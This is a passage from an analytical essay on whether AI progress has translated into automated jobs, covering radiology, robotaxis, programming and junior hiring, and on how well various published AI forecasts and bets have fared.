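The medallists' objection is a good answer to someone who says that machines have taken over everything mathematicians do, but it doesn't show that the machines failed to solve the problems. Maynard accepts both points in International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). He was "super excited" that somebody had solved the problem but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI.

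People can also test whether an AI system understands its proof. They could ask it to explain the proof to specialists, answer their questions, and say which steps would still work if the problem changed. The specialists could then try to use what they learned to prove a related result. In March, Klowden and Tao wrote that explaining and defending the thinking behind a proof was a test that still separated people from AI. They also asked whether mathematicians would have to move the goalposts again if a machine passed it.

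## Whether success at a task leads to automation of the job

Besides proving theorems, mathematicians teach, supervise students and check other people's work. Somebody would still have to do those other tasks even if a machine could prove any theorem. People who forecast the end of an occupation are often thinking of only one of its tasks. After a machine can do that task, several things still have to happen before an employer no longer needs the worker, and any of them can take years.

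### The steps between a task and a job

Suppose a worker spends a share s of the week on tasks that a machine takes over completely, while the other tasks take as long as before. An employer with a fixed amount of work then needs only 1 − s times as many people. If the machine does a third of the job, the employer could cut a third of the posts, even though nobody's whole job can be automated. The fact that a job consists of many tasks is therefore a good reason to expect the occupation to survive, but not to expect it to employ as many people.

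The machine also has to be reliable. A demonstration may consist of a single task, but finished work can require a hundred steps that all have to succeed. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that all of them succeed is p^100:

0.99^100 ≈ 0.37

0.999^100 ≈ 0.90

If one uncorrected mistake is enough to ruin a 100-step project, a system that gets 99% of steps right fails at nearly two thirds of such projects. METR reports time horizons for 50% and 80% success, rates at which an employer could seldom leave the work unchecked. But the same arithmetic should worry people who are sceptical of automation, because an improvement from 99% to 99.9% looks small on a chart and turns a system that usually fails into one that usually succeeds. A system that still made as many mistakes but noticed and repaired nine out of ten of them would improve just as much.

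Otherwise a person has to check the output. Say the task takes a person time t, checking the machine's version takes time v, and a fraction f of the machine's attempts are so bad that the person has to start again. Using the machine saves time only if

v + f·t < t, or v < (1 − f)·t

If a task takes a person an hour and one in five of a model's attempts is unusable, using the model saves time on average only if checking each attempt takes less than 48 minutes. Programmers can often check code in seconds by running automated tests, but a doctor who has to examine the whole scan again before signing the report saves very little time.

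Someone must also be responsible for mistakes. A professional who signs a report can be sued or lose a licence, and an employer who replaces the professional with software has to take on that risk or persuade the software company to take it.

Cheaper output can raise demand, sometimes enough to increase employment. If workers become g times as productive, prices fall in proportion, and each 1% fall in price raises sales by about ε%, then the number of workers changes by a factor of g^(ε−1). When productivity doubles, employment falls by 29% if ε is 0.5 and rises by 41% if ε is 1.5. Since ε depends on customers, observing the machine's performance isn't enough to predict which will happen.

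### Radiology

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who later won a Nobel Prize, said at a 2016 conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. According to The New Republic, he called it "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he added that it might take ten. The article's author, a doctor in training, knows people who chose other careers because of such predictions.

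Hinton had some reason to be confident about AI's ability to read the images. Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* describes CheXNet, a model released the following year. Trained on more than 100,000 chest X-rays, it could detect pneumonia more accurately than a panel of qualified radiologists. US regulators have since cleared more than 700 AI models for radiology, according to Slashdot's summary of her article, also titled *AI Isn't Replacing Radiologists*. Some products now check for many conditions at once. SimonMed, a chain with more than 180 imaging centres, is installing software that looks for 26 findings on abdominal and pelvic CT scans and moves urgent cases up its radiologists' queue.

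The ten years in Hinton's prediction have passed, and American radiologists are in short supply. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, reports that their number grew by about 10% over the decade and that their average pay rose 9% in a year to $571,000 in 2025. Radiology Business' *Match Day 2026* (2026) reports that hospitals offered 1,478 training posts this year, 5% more than in 2025. According to RT Medical's *Match Day 2026*, applicants for diagnostic radiology have fallen 14% from their 2023 peak to 1,741, but they still outnumbered the 1,241 diagnostic posts, and hospitals filled 97.6% of those posts. Official projections reported in CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* show employment of radiologists growing by 5% between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations.

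The usual explanation is that reading scans is only one part of the job. Christoph Herpfer, an economist quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez, argues that doctors who spend less time on one task spend more on the others. Radiologists' caseload also grew by 25% between 2018 and early 2025.

These two facts don't explain the shortage by themselves. Employment grew mostly because AI had not taken over the reading of images. According to Mousa, radiologists spend 36% of their time on this. If AI had taken over all of it in 2018, with no checking, and the rest of the work had grown by 25% along with the caseload, hospitals would have needed a fifth fewer radiologists by 2025 (1.25 × 0.64 = 0.80). But the models work less well outside the laboratory, losing up to 20 percentage points of accuracy when they move to a different hospital, and only 48% of radiologists use AI at all. Gans, an economist who heard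 Hinton's talk, adds that somebody still has to choose the right model for each case, if there is one.

Checking AI's output takes up much of the time that AI might save. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection software can slow radiologists down, because they have to work out which detections are false. Better software still needs checking, and the checking is duller. Smithsonian Magazine reports his point that a radiologist would then be looking for a rare mistake among many correct decisions.

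The law also keeps a doctor involved. Medicare and Medicaid, the American public health insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading, and it is unclear who would be liable if AI missed a disease. Some hospital managers think these rules are now the main obstacle. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, said that AI could already replace "a great deal of radiologists" (quoted in AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk*).

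David Lubarsky, another hospital chief executive, made a narrower claim. In *Radiologists Aren't Being Replaced by AI*, an article by the software vendor Rad AI, he says that AI is right 99.97% of the time about low-risk patients whose scans are essentially negative. This is weak evidence that the software can detect disease, because a program that called every scan negative would be right about all of these patients and miss every tumour in the others. Hospitals that want to drop the human reading need to know how often the software calls a scan negative when something is wrong.

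The Decoder reports that Hinton later told *The New York Times* that he had focused too narrowly on image analysis and overestimated how fast the field would move, but that he still thinks he was right about the direction. He may be right, but his advice was still bad because it depended on the whole profession becoming unnecessary by about the time the students he was advising qualified.

### Driving

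Forecasts about self-driving cars were also far too early. In 2012 Google co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would have access to self-driving cars within five years. In 2016 John Zimmer, the president of the ride-hailing company Lyft, forecast that they would provide most of its rides within five years. In April 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the next year. These forecasts were based on test cars that already drove long distances with few interventions, on roads their engineers had chosen.

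None of these predictions came true on time. Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix in October 2020. Tesla gave its first paid robotaxi rides in June 2025, in one part of Austin, with an employee in the passenger seat. By early 2026 Waymo was giving about 400,000 rides a week in several American cities, which is less than 0.2% of the number of trips and deliveries Uber arranges worldwide.

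A taxi driver's work is much closer to a single task than a radiologist's, so the bundle explains little of the delay. Reliability explains more. With an empty driver's seat, nobody in the car can correct a mistake, and the human standard is high. Americans die in road accidents at a rate of a little over one per 100 million miles driven. Suppose a company wants to show with 95% confidence that its cars cause no more than one death per 100 million miles. Even if they never kill anyone, they have to drive n miles, where

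e^(−n/100,000,000) = 0.05

which makes n about 300 million. An hour's faultless demonstration is about 30 miles. It can show that the car handles ordinary traffic, but says almost nothing about the accidents that matter most.

Robotaxi companies have mostly settled who is liable by owning and operating the cars themselves, so a single accident can end their business. In October 2023, a Cruise car in San Francisco struck a woman whom another car had knocked into its path and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits, and Cruise's owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi project the following year.

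Driverless services still employ people to clean, charge and recover the cars, and to guide them remotely when the software can't resolve a situation. But of the three occupations, driving is the only one in which a machine now does the central task without a human checking each result. A Waymo ride has no driver, so it replaces a driver's work unless the passenger would otherwise have stayed at home or driven. Forecasters in the 2010s correctly predicted this but expected it many years too soon. In most of the world, a professional driver who took their advice and quit in 2016 would have done so at least a decade too early.

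### Programming

In March 2025, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would write 90% of code in three to six months and essentially all of it in twelve. He also said that programmers would still have to specify what they wanted and make the larger design decisions.

Five months before the forecast, Google had said that AI generated more than a quarter of its new code, which engineers then reviewed. Daniotti and colleagues (2026), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a classifier to recognise AI-written Python functions and estimated that AI wrote 29% of those produced in the United States. AI had raised output by only 3.6% by the end of 2024, according to Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*, which says that the gains went entirely to experienced programmers.

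Amodei's forecast was wrong on both dates if applied to all code. For the companies that use AI most, it was about a year too early. Anthropic says that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI was the labelled author of about 90% of code changes at one software company in April 2026.

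The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of how much human work it replaces. If a programmer still writes 100 lines a day and an AI system adds 900 more, AI writes 90% of the code but has replaced none of the programmer's work. The extra 900 lines may be valuable, or they may be code that nobody would have paid for before.

He and colleagues also measured how much the company's developers produced. In June 2025 its chief technology officer had told engineers to double their output within a year, counted in merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before accepting. The researchers followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 to 44.3.

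Some of that rise would have happened anyway, so He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the change for developers whose AI use stayed the same that month. Their main estimate is that AI increased output by 46%. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI. Two stricter methods gave increases of only about 14% and 18%, and the second was not statistically significant. The gain was also much larger in newer parts of the code than in parts from before 2022. The company was an unusually favourable setting because its developers had unlimited use of commercial AI tools.

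He and colleagues also found that code review had shifted from people toward automated tools. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half. The share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that got a review with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from roughly 19% to 84%. Despite this, the share of changes the company had to undo did not rise. That gives mild support to the view that machines can take over the checking too, but a count of undone changes doesn't capture security holes or code that will be hard to maintain.

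Something similar may be happening at AI developers. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that in these developers' open-source projects, people reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for pull requests that did show signs of it. The gap disappears when each contributor counts equally, so it comes from a small number of very prolific accounts.

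A company sells finished software rather than pull requests. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed the effect of AI tools from the first lines of code to the released product. It compared more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where programmers store and share code, with similar developers a year earlier. The table gives its estimates for developers who had adopted all three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone.

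| Measure of output | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues explain the decline by human bottlenecks. In their model, each stage combines the output of the stage before with human effort, and the two are hard to substitute for each other. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. A simplified version with equal weights shows what this means. If X is the amount of code, H the human effort that goes into reviewing and releasing it, and both start at 1, output is

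Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Doubling X while H stays the same raises Y by 21%, and making X infinite raises it by only 26%. After the first doubling, the company therefore gains little from writing code faster. To raise Y much further, it has to speed up or automate the human stage. The same equation implies a large gain from doing so, which is why the fall in human review matters so much. If machines can review and release code reliably, the bottleneck will disappear and the estimates in the table will be out of date.

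Demand may be another limit. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps on several large marketplaces but no increase in the use of new apps in their first three months. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them. If customers don't want much more software, higher productivity will eventually mean fewer programmers. But the marketplaces leave out software that companies write for themselves or sell to other companies, which is a very large part of the industry.

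### Young workers

If employers were replacing people with AI, the effect would likely appear first among junior office workers, who do many of the simple written tasks that language models do well. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records of millions of Americans and found no general loss of jobs. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations. That gap had been 15% a year earlier. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

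The 19% is the fall in young workers' employment in the exposed occupations relative to the others. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment fell by about 11% in the exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the others, and 0.89/1.10 is about 0.81. The 19% is not the share of young workers who lost their jobs, and most of the adjustment came from employers hiring fewer people rather than dismissing them. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI mainly to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising where they use it mainly as an aid.

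Tucker (2026), in *You’re (not) Hired*, found a similar pattern in US government data. Early-career employment in the most exposed combinations of state and industry fell by 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release.

Remote work is the main rival to AI as an explanation for the decline in junior hiring. Many jobs that AI can help with can also be done from home, and employers may be reluctant to hire beginners they cannot supervise in person. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) examines 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in four English-speaking countries. Taken separately, exposure to AI and exposure to remote work each predicted a fall of about five percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When the paper estimates the two together, the effect of remote work remains, but the effect of AI shrinks sharply and often cannot be distinguished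 from zero.

The timing also suggests that remote work explains the decline in junior hiring better than AI does. The Harvard economist David Deming points out in Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* that the decline began in early 2022, months before ChatGPT came out. Tucker's finding that hiring fell immediately after the release is also hard to explain by AI use, since very few firms could have reorganised their work around a chatbot by early 2023. Some may have stopped hiring beginners because they expected automation to reduce the number of people they would need later.

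Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer that their gap survives when they control for remote work, and that exposed young workers had only returned to their pre-pandemic position by November 2022 and fell well below it afterwards. The gap also kept growing until mid-2026, which a one-off shift to working from home doesn't easily explain. But they concede that it shrinks when they account for education, that some of the trends began before people used AI widely, and that the gap is larger in their data than in national surveys. One team measures the number of young people in an occupation, while the other measures their share of new hires. Because exposure to AI and exposure to remote work are so closely related, both results depend heavily on the few occupations where they differ, such as receptionists, who have to be on site but do much that a chatbot could do.

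Unemployment figures don't settle the question. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (Rost and Stephany, 2026) cites a 2026 study by Fairlie and Wu that found no significant relative increase in unemployment among recent American graduates. That finding is compatible with the 19% gap if graduates who can't become programmers or analysts find other work. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* argues that AI is probably not the cause of the weak job market, because unemployment also rose for young people without degrees. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) weakens that argument. It found that 37% of workers in the most exposed quarter of occupations have no bachelor's degree, many of them in office support, and that the decline in young workers occurred in that group.

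Rost and Stephany ran an experiment on managers at 1,435 German firms in the summer of 2026. They asked each manager to imagine that the firm had a lasting need for more capacity. Some read that the need was for standardised entry-level work, and others that it was for entry-level work requiring judgement and knowledge of the context. Managers in the second group were less willing to use AI instead of hiring somebody, by 0.54 points on a five-point scale. All the managers also answered a question about their own firm, and on average they expected AI to reduce hiring over the next two years, most of all for beginners. Rost and Stephany had predicted an increase for experienced staff, but the managers expected a decrease there too.

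These are intentions, and managers can be as wrong about AI as anyone else. But the intentions suggest that whether a firm replaces a beginner depends more on the work than on the job title. The American evidence shows fairly clearly that beginners in office occupations have had a harder time since 2022. It doesn't yet show how much of this is due to AI, and even if AI caused the whole 19%, those occupations would be far from automated.

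### What would show that the gap is closing

More impressive demonstrations won't answer the question, since in radiology and programming the machines were good at the task years before anyone could see a large effect on employment. Better evidence would come from changes in how people work and whom firms pay:

- Insurers start to pay for some scans that no doctor has read, and hospitals that use AI this way employ fewer radiologists per scan without missing more disease.
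- Robotaxi companies open in new cities within weeks rather than years, need fewer support staff per car, and paid driving work falls in the cities they serve.
- Releases and use of software grow nearly as fast as the amount of code, and human review keeps falling without more failures or security holes.
- Software companies maintain their products with fewer programmers, at a time when sales are steady or growing.
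- Firms that adopt AI cut junior hiring more than similar firms that don't, including in jobs that people can't do from home, and experienced workers begin to lose ground as well.

Any one of these signs could have another cause. A hospital may have fewer radiologists because it can't find any to hire, and a software company may cut staff because it hired too many people during a boom. If an employer maintains its output with fewer people, and they are not working longer hours or sending the work elsewhere, automation is by far the most likely explanation.

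## Whose forecasts came true

Hinton and Amodei gave dates, so anyone can check that their forecasts about radiologists and code were too early. Most statements about the future are harder to check. According to Harford's *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (2026), the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed in the 1980s that highly respected analysts of the cold war disagreed fundamentally about how it was going and what would happen next. Tetlock then collected thousands of experts' forecasts and scored them. A similar comparison for AI has to use statements about what a system would be able to do, and by when.

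### Why people misremember forecasts

People remember accurate forecasts better than wrong ones. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year account of how he expected AI to develop. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that "he got it all right", then lists exceptions. He expected AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but it did so in 2022, and the AI propaganda he expected did not appear. His record is still impressive, but few people remember the other forecasts from 2021. If a thousand people each guessed the outcomes of ten coin flips, one of them would probably get all ten right.

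Vague wording also makes forecasts look better than they were. *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025), a rare dated list from a sceptic, forecasts that AI will still not be "meaningfully self-improving" at the end of 2027. METR has since attributed most of Anthropic's faster progress to AI. Whether that refutes the forecast depends on what "meaningfully" means. A forecast without a date, such as Musk's about mathematics, can never be proved wrong.

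The State of AI Report, an annual review run by investors, is unusual in publishing its misses as well as its hits. Of 69 forecasts made from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. These totals are hard to interpret without knowing how likely each event seemed beforehand, because anyone can get a perfect record by predicting the obvious.

Probabilities make a fairer score possible. The Brier score is the average of (p − o)², where p is the probability a forecaster gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. Suppose somebody gives each of ten events an 80% chance, and seven of them happen. The score is

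(7 × 0.2² + 3 × 0.8²) / 10 = 0.22

Forecasting 50% every time would have scored 0.25, and forecasting 70% every time would have scored 0.21. Scores depend on how hard the questions are, so they are only comparable between people who answered the same ones.

### Marcus's questions for GPT-2 and GPT-3

In January 2020 Gary Marcus published a list of simple prompts that OpenAI's GPT-2 had completed badly. In one prompt, six frogs sat on a log, two left and three joined, and GPT-2 put the number of frogs at 17. That August, he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis did the same for GPT-3. In one of their prompts, a thirsty person accidentally pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice, and GPT-3 continued the story by having the person drink it and die.

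Later models learned to answer such questions. In 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander tried many of the GPT-2 prompts on GPT-3, which did much better. A reader later said on Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, that models now handled Marcus's GPT-2 examples perfectly well. Marcus had published the questions, so later models may have been trained on them, but this can't explain why models also improved so much on new questions.

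Marcus had accurately described what GPT-2 did. His description, like Dreyfus's sentence about amateur chess, wasn't a forecast. But he also concluded that such systems lacked an adequate representation of meaning, which gave readers a reason to expect similar models to keep failing. Those models mostly stopped failing.

In the same discussion, someone who appears to be Marcus asked which of his claims had been wrong. He said his main claim, from 2022, was that "pure scaling of training data" would not fix false statements and poor reasoning. This is hard to test because the claim has no deadline and because companies, besides adding data, trained models by reinforcement learning and gave them tools.

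### Alexander's bet on image generation

In June 2022 OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 could capture the general feel of a description but often mixed up its parts. Scott Alexander expected "a few months of future research" to fix such problems. A commenter called Vitor replied that solving them seemed "AI-complete", meaning as hard as building human-level AI, and offered to bet. Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* quotes Vitor's objection.

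Surge AI, a company that labels data for AI developers, lists the five prompts:

- a stained-glass library scene in which a woman has a raven on her shoulder, and the raven holds a key in its mouth;
- an oil painting of a cat in a top hat, with a man looking at it in a factory;
- a digital picture of a child riding through a desert on a llama with a bell on its tail;
- a 3D image of an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick;
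- pixel art of a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball.

Alexander would win if a model got at least three of the five right by June 2025, with ten attempts at each. Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* gives the stake as $100, while Surge AI gives it as $3,000.

Alexander claimed victory that September, based on pictures from Google's Imagen, but an independent evaluation found them insufficient. In December 2022, Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, opened the question *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022). The 85 forecasters who answered gave a 90% chance of a win in 2023, but no model won that year. OpenAI's DALL-E 3 and the image generator Midjourney both failed. Surge AI judged that DALL-E 3 was close but still had trouble with the key, the bell and the lipstick. In late 2024 an informal test, *Checking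 in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3*, found that Google's newer model managed every prompt except the raven. ChatGPT 4o met the terms in June 2025, according to a summary of Alexander's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (2025).

Alexander won, but the solution took about three years instead of a few months. Vitor's forecast was further off, unless one thinks that ChatGPT 4o had human-level intelligence.

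In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepts that Alexander won the bet as written, but disputes that AI has mastered compositionality, the ability to understand and build wholes from their parts. The bet used five prompts, which are a small sample of that ability. The objection is more than an excuse for losing, because Surge AI had raised the same doubt while it still expected Alexander to win, asking how well the bet measured image understanding.

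### Steinhardt's forecasts for MATH

Jacob Steinhardt's research group at Berkeley created MATH, a benchmark of problems from mathematics competitions. In August 2021, when the best system solved 6.9% of them, the group started a forecasting contest with cash prizes. The forecasters expected the best system to solve 12.7% by 30 June 2022 and a little over 50% by June 2025. Steinhardt was surprised that the 2025 forecast was so high.

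*AI Forecasting One Year In* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports that the best score on 30 June 2022 was 50.3%, roughly the level expected for 2025. That result came out on the day the forecast fell due. A day earlier, the best score was about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have looked slightly too high.

Some of the error may have come from the contest's software, which limited how much uncertainty forecasters could express. But Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group with a good record, about $2,500 for a forecast without that limit. The group gave only about a one in four chance that the best score in 2026 would exceed 50.3%.

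The contest also covered three other benchmarks. Models scored about 68% on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams, compared with a forecast of 57.1%. They also did somewhat better than forecast at recognising actions in videos. They did worse than forecast on the third benchmark, which measures robustness by testing whether models can classify images altered to fool them.

People who tried again did better. In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecast for June 2023. The best MATH score that June was 69.6%, close to the middle of the range he expected, and Metaculus did about as well. In *AI Forecasting Two Years In*, Steinhardt (2023) ranks both above the AI experts in a separate tournament, and ranks those experts above the tournament's "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record on questions of all kinds. The best score was 94.8% by the start of 2025, according to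 the Metaculus question *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (Barnett, 2021).

### Tournaments and panels

In that tournament, held in 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 experts and superforecasters about dangers to humanity. Its report *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 of the 172 questions to be resolved. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and AI experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. Their Brier scores on this question were about 0.95 and 0.84, where lower is better and a 50% forecast would have scored 0.25.

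Both groups also gave low probabilities to the scores that models reached on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, a test of reading long texts. Across these three benchmarks and the Olympiad, the superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%. All four results depended on language models improving, so it is better to think of them as one large surprise. If they had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a chance of about one in 30,000 that all four would happen.

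The participants underestimated progress in some technologies but overestimated it in others. They expected green hydrogen to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and machines to capture far more carbon dioxide from the air than they did. Across all the questions, the typical participant did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a regular panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In late 2025, for *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, panelists forecast the best AI score on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. Earlier models had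 solved only one each, but three between them, which makes the jump look smaller. The experts clearly underestimated the score, but 15 problems are too few to show how much they underestimated programming ability.

In spring 2026 the panel also forecast METR's time horizon at 80% success. The longest horizon at the time was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR added Claude Mythos Preview, at 3.1 hours, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The median expert expected an eight-hour horizon by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. If the horizon kept doubling every seven months, it would reach eight hours in early 2027.

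*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution in 2026. A solution within the first year or so suggests that the experts expected one too late, though it doesn't make their 60% forecast wrong. Aidan McLau, an enthusiast, expected one too early. According to *2025 in AI predictions*, he gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve such a problem in 2025.

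### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027*, the scenario that Kokotajlo and his colleagues published in April 2025, describes AI automating its own development and becoming superintelligent during 2027. It contains many specific numbers, so readers can check it before that year. It isn't quite a forecast, though. In AXRP's interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, a co-author, says that the scenario's timeline resembled Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, but that a story with so much detail is less likely to come true in full.

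In early 2026, AI Futures Project graded its own numerical predictions for 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that progress had been about 65% as fast as in the AI 2027 scenario. In the scenario, the rapid phase starts about 21 months after publication and ends after about 33. Dividing both by 0.65 gives about 32 and 51 months, so the phase would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The group expected growth in computing power to slow, so it moved these dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030.

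The 65% depends partly on how they combined the predictions. They averaged within categories first, because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power. If each prediction had counted equally, the average would have been 75%.

The scenario forecast a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. It forecast $18 billion in annualised revenue for OpenAI, which reached about $20 billion. In a later discussion on Second Thoughts, a co-author said that revenue had moved further ahead of the scenario.

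The largest shortfall was in how much AI speeds up AI research. The forecasters had lowered their estimate of how much AI was already helping in early 2025, so a good part of the shortfall comes from a starting estimate that was too high. METR had also run an experiment in which experienced programmers took longer with early-2025 AI tools than without them.

At the end of 2025, the time horizon was in line with the forecast's central model, though well behind the forecast's published graph, which contained an error. The model implied an 80% horizon of about 120 hours, or three working weeks, by the end of 2026. Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was 3.1 hours in May, so the horizon would have to double about every six weeks to reach that level. METR's fastest estimate of the doubling time was 89 days, for the 50% horizon.

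### The bet between Marcus and Brundage

In June 2022, Wadhwa and Marcus challenged Elon Musk to a $500,000 bet on his forecast of AGI by 2029 (*Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*). Musk did not take the bet.

Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, did accept a challenge. His bet with Marcus, set out in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, covers ten tasks. If AI systems can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise Brundage will give $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses. A panel of judges will decide.

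These odds show much more about Brundage's confidence than about Marcus's. Suppose each of them cares only about the expected size of the donations. If p is the probability that AI succeeds, the bet favours Brundage only when

2,000p > 20,000(1 − p), or p > 10/11 ≈ 0.91

Marcus could therefore have accepted the bet even if he thought AI had a 90% chance of success. If he wins, Brundage was probably overconfident, but Marcus may still have misjudged how fast AI would progress.

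Three of the ten tasks require a Pulitzer-worthy book, an Oscar-worthy screenplay and a Nobel-worthy scientific discovery. Brundage wins only if AI completes at least eight tasks, so it has to manage at least one of these three. In an early copy of Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, 54 forecasters gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. They did so before the mathematical results of 2026, which make the scientific discovery look more attainable. The judges would still have to decide whether a proof counts as a scientific discovery and how much human help to allow. The bet remains open until the end of 2027.

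Marcus also forecast in 2025 that no single system would do more than four of the tasks by the end of that year. This forecast is a better test of his expectations than the bet because it gives a number of tasks for a particular year.

### Forecasts of general AI

Most forecasts of general AI have moved earlier in the past few years. AI Impacts, Katja Grace's research group, repeated its 2016 survey of AI researchers in 2022 and 2023. In 2022, researchers gave machines an even chance of being able to do every task better than people by about 2060, about the same as in 2016. In 2023, after ChatGPT's release, that date fell to 2047. The date for automating every occupation also moved earlier, from 2164 to 2116. On Metaculus, the median date for a first general AI system fell from around mid-century in 2020 to the early 2030s a few years later, and has moved much less since.

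In 2026, the institute's panel gave later dates, using a demanding definition. A commercial system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree by 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the median date is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Taken together as one person's forecast, the experts' medians imply about a 40% chance (0.8 × 0.5) of such agreement by 2050.

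The panel had not answered this question before, so its answers can't show whether opinions changed. But on a ten-point scale of how much AI will have changed society by 2040, the same experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months, and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89.

The *AI 2027* forecasts moved the other way for a time. Their dates became later during 2025, and in early 2026 Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of coding was 2029. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates slightly earlier again, and in November Kokotajlo wrote that the intelligence explosion seemed to be coming in 2027 after all.

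None of the forecast dates has arrived yet. When forecasters move a date earlier, something has surprised them, but the new date may still be wrong. Forecasters who expect to keep moving their dates earlier should give an earlier date now.

### Were experts too slow and enthusiasts too fast?

A common summary is that experts expected slower progress on benchmarks than occurred, while enthusiasts expected real-world effects sooner than they came. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said similarly that models become impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict.

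The best single test is a survey of 421 people at the start of 2025, whose forecasts Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares with what happened by the end of the year. The respondents were mostly enthusiasts about automation, since half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
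| RE-Bench (machine-learning research, human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

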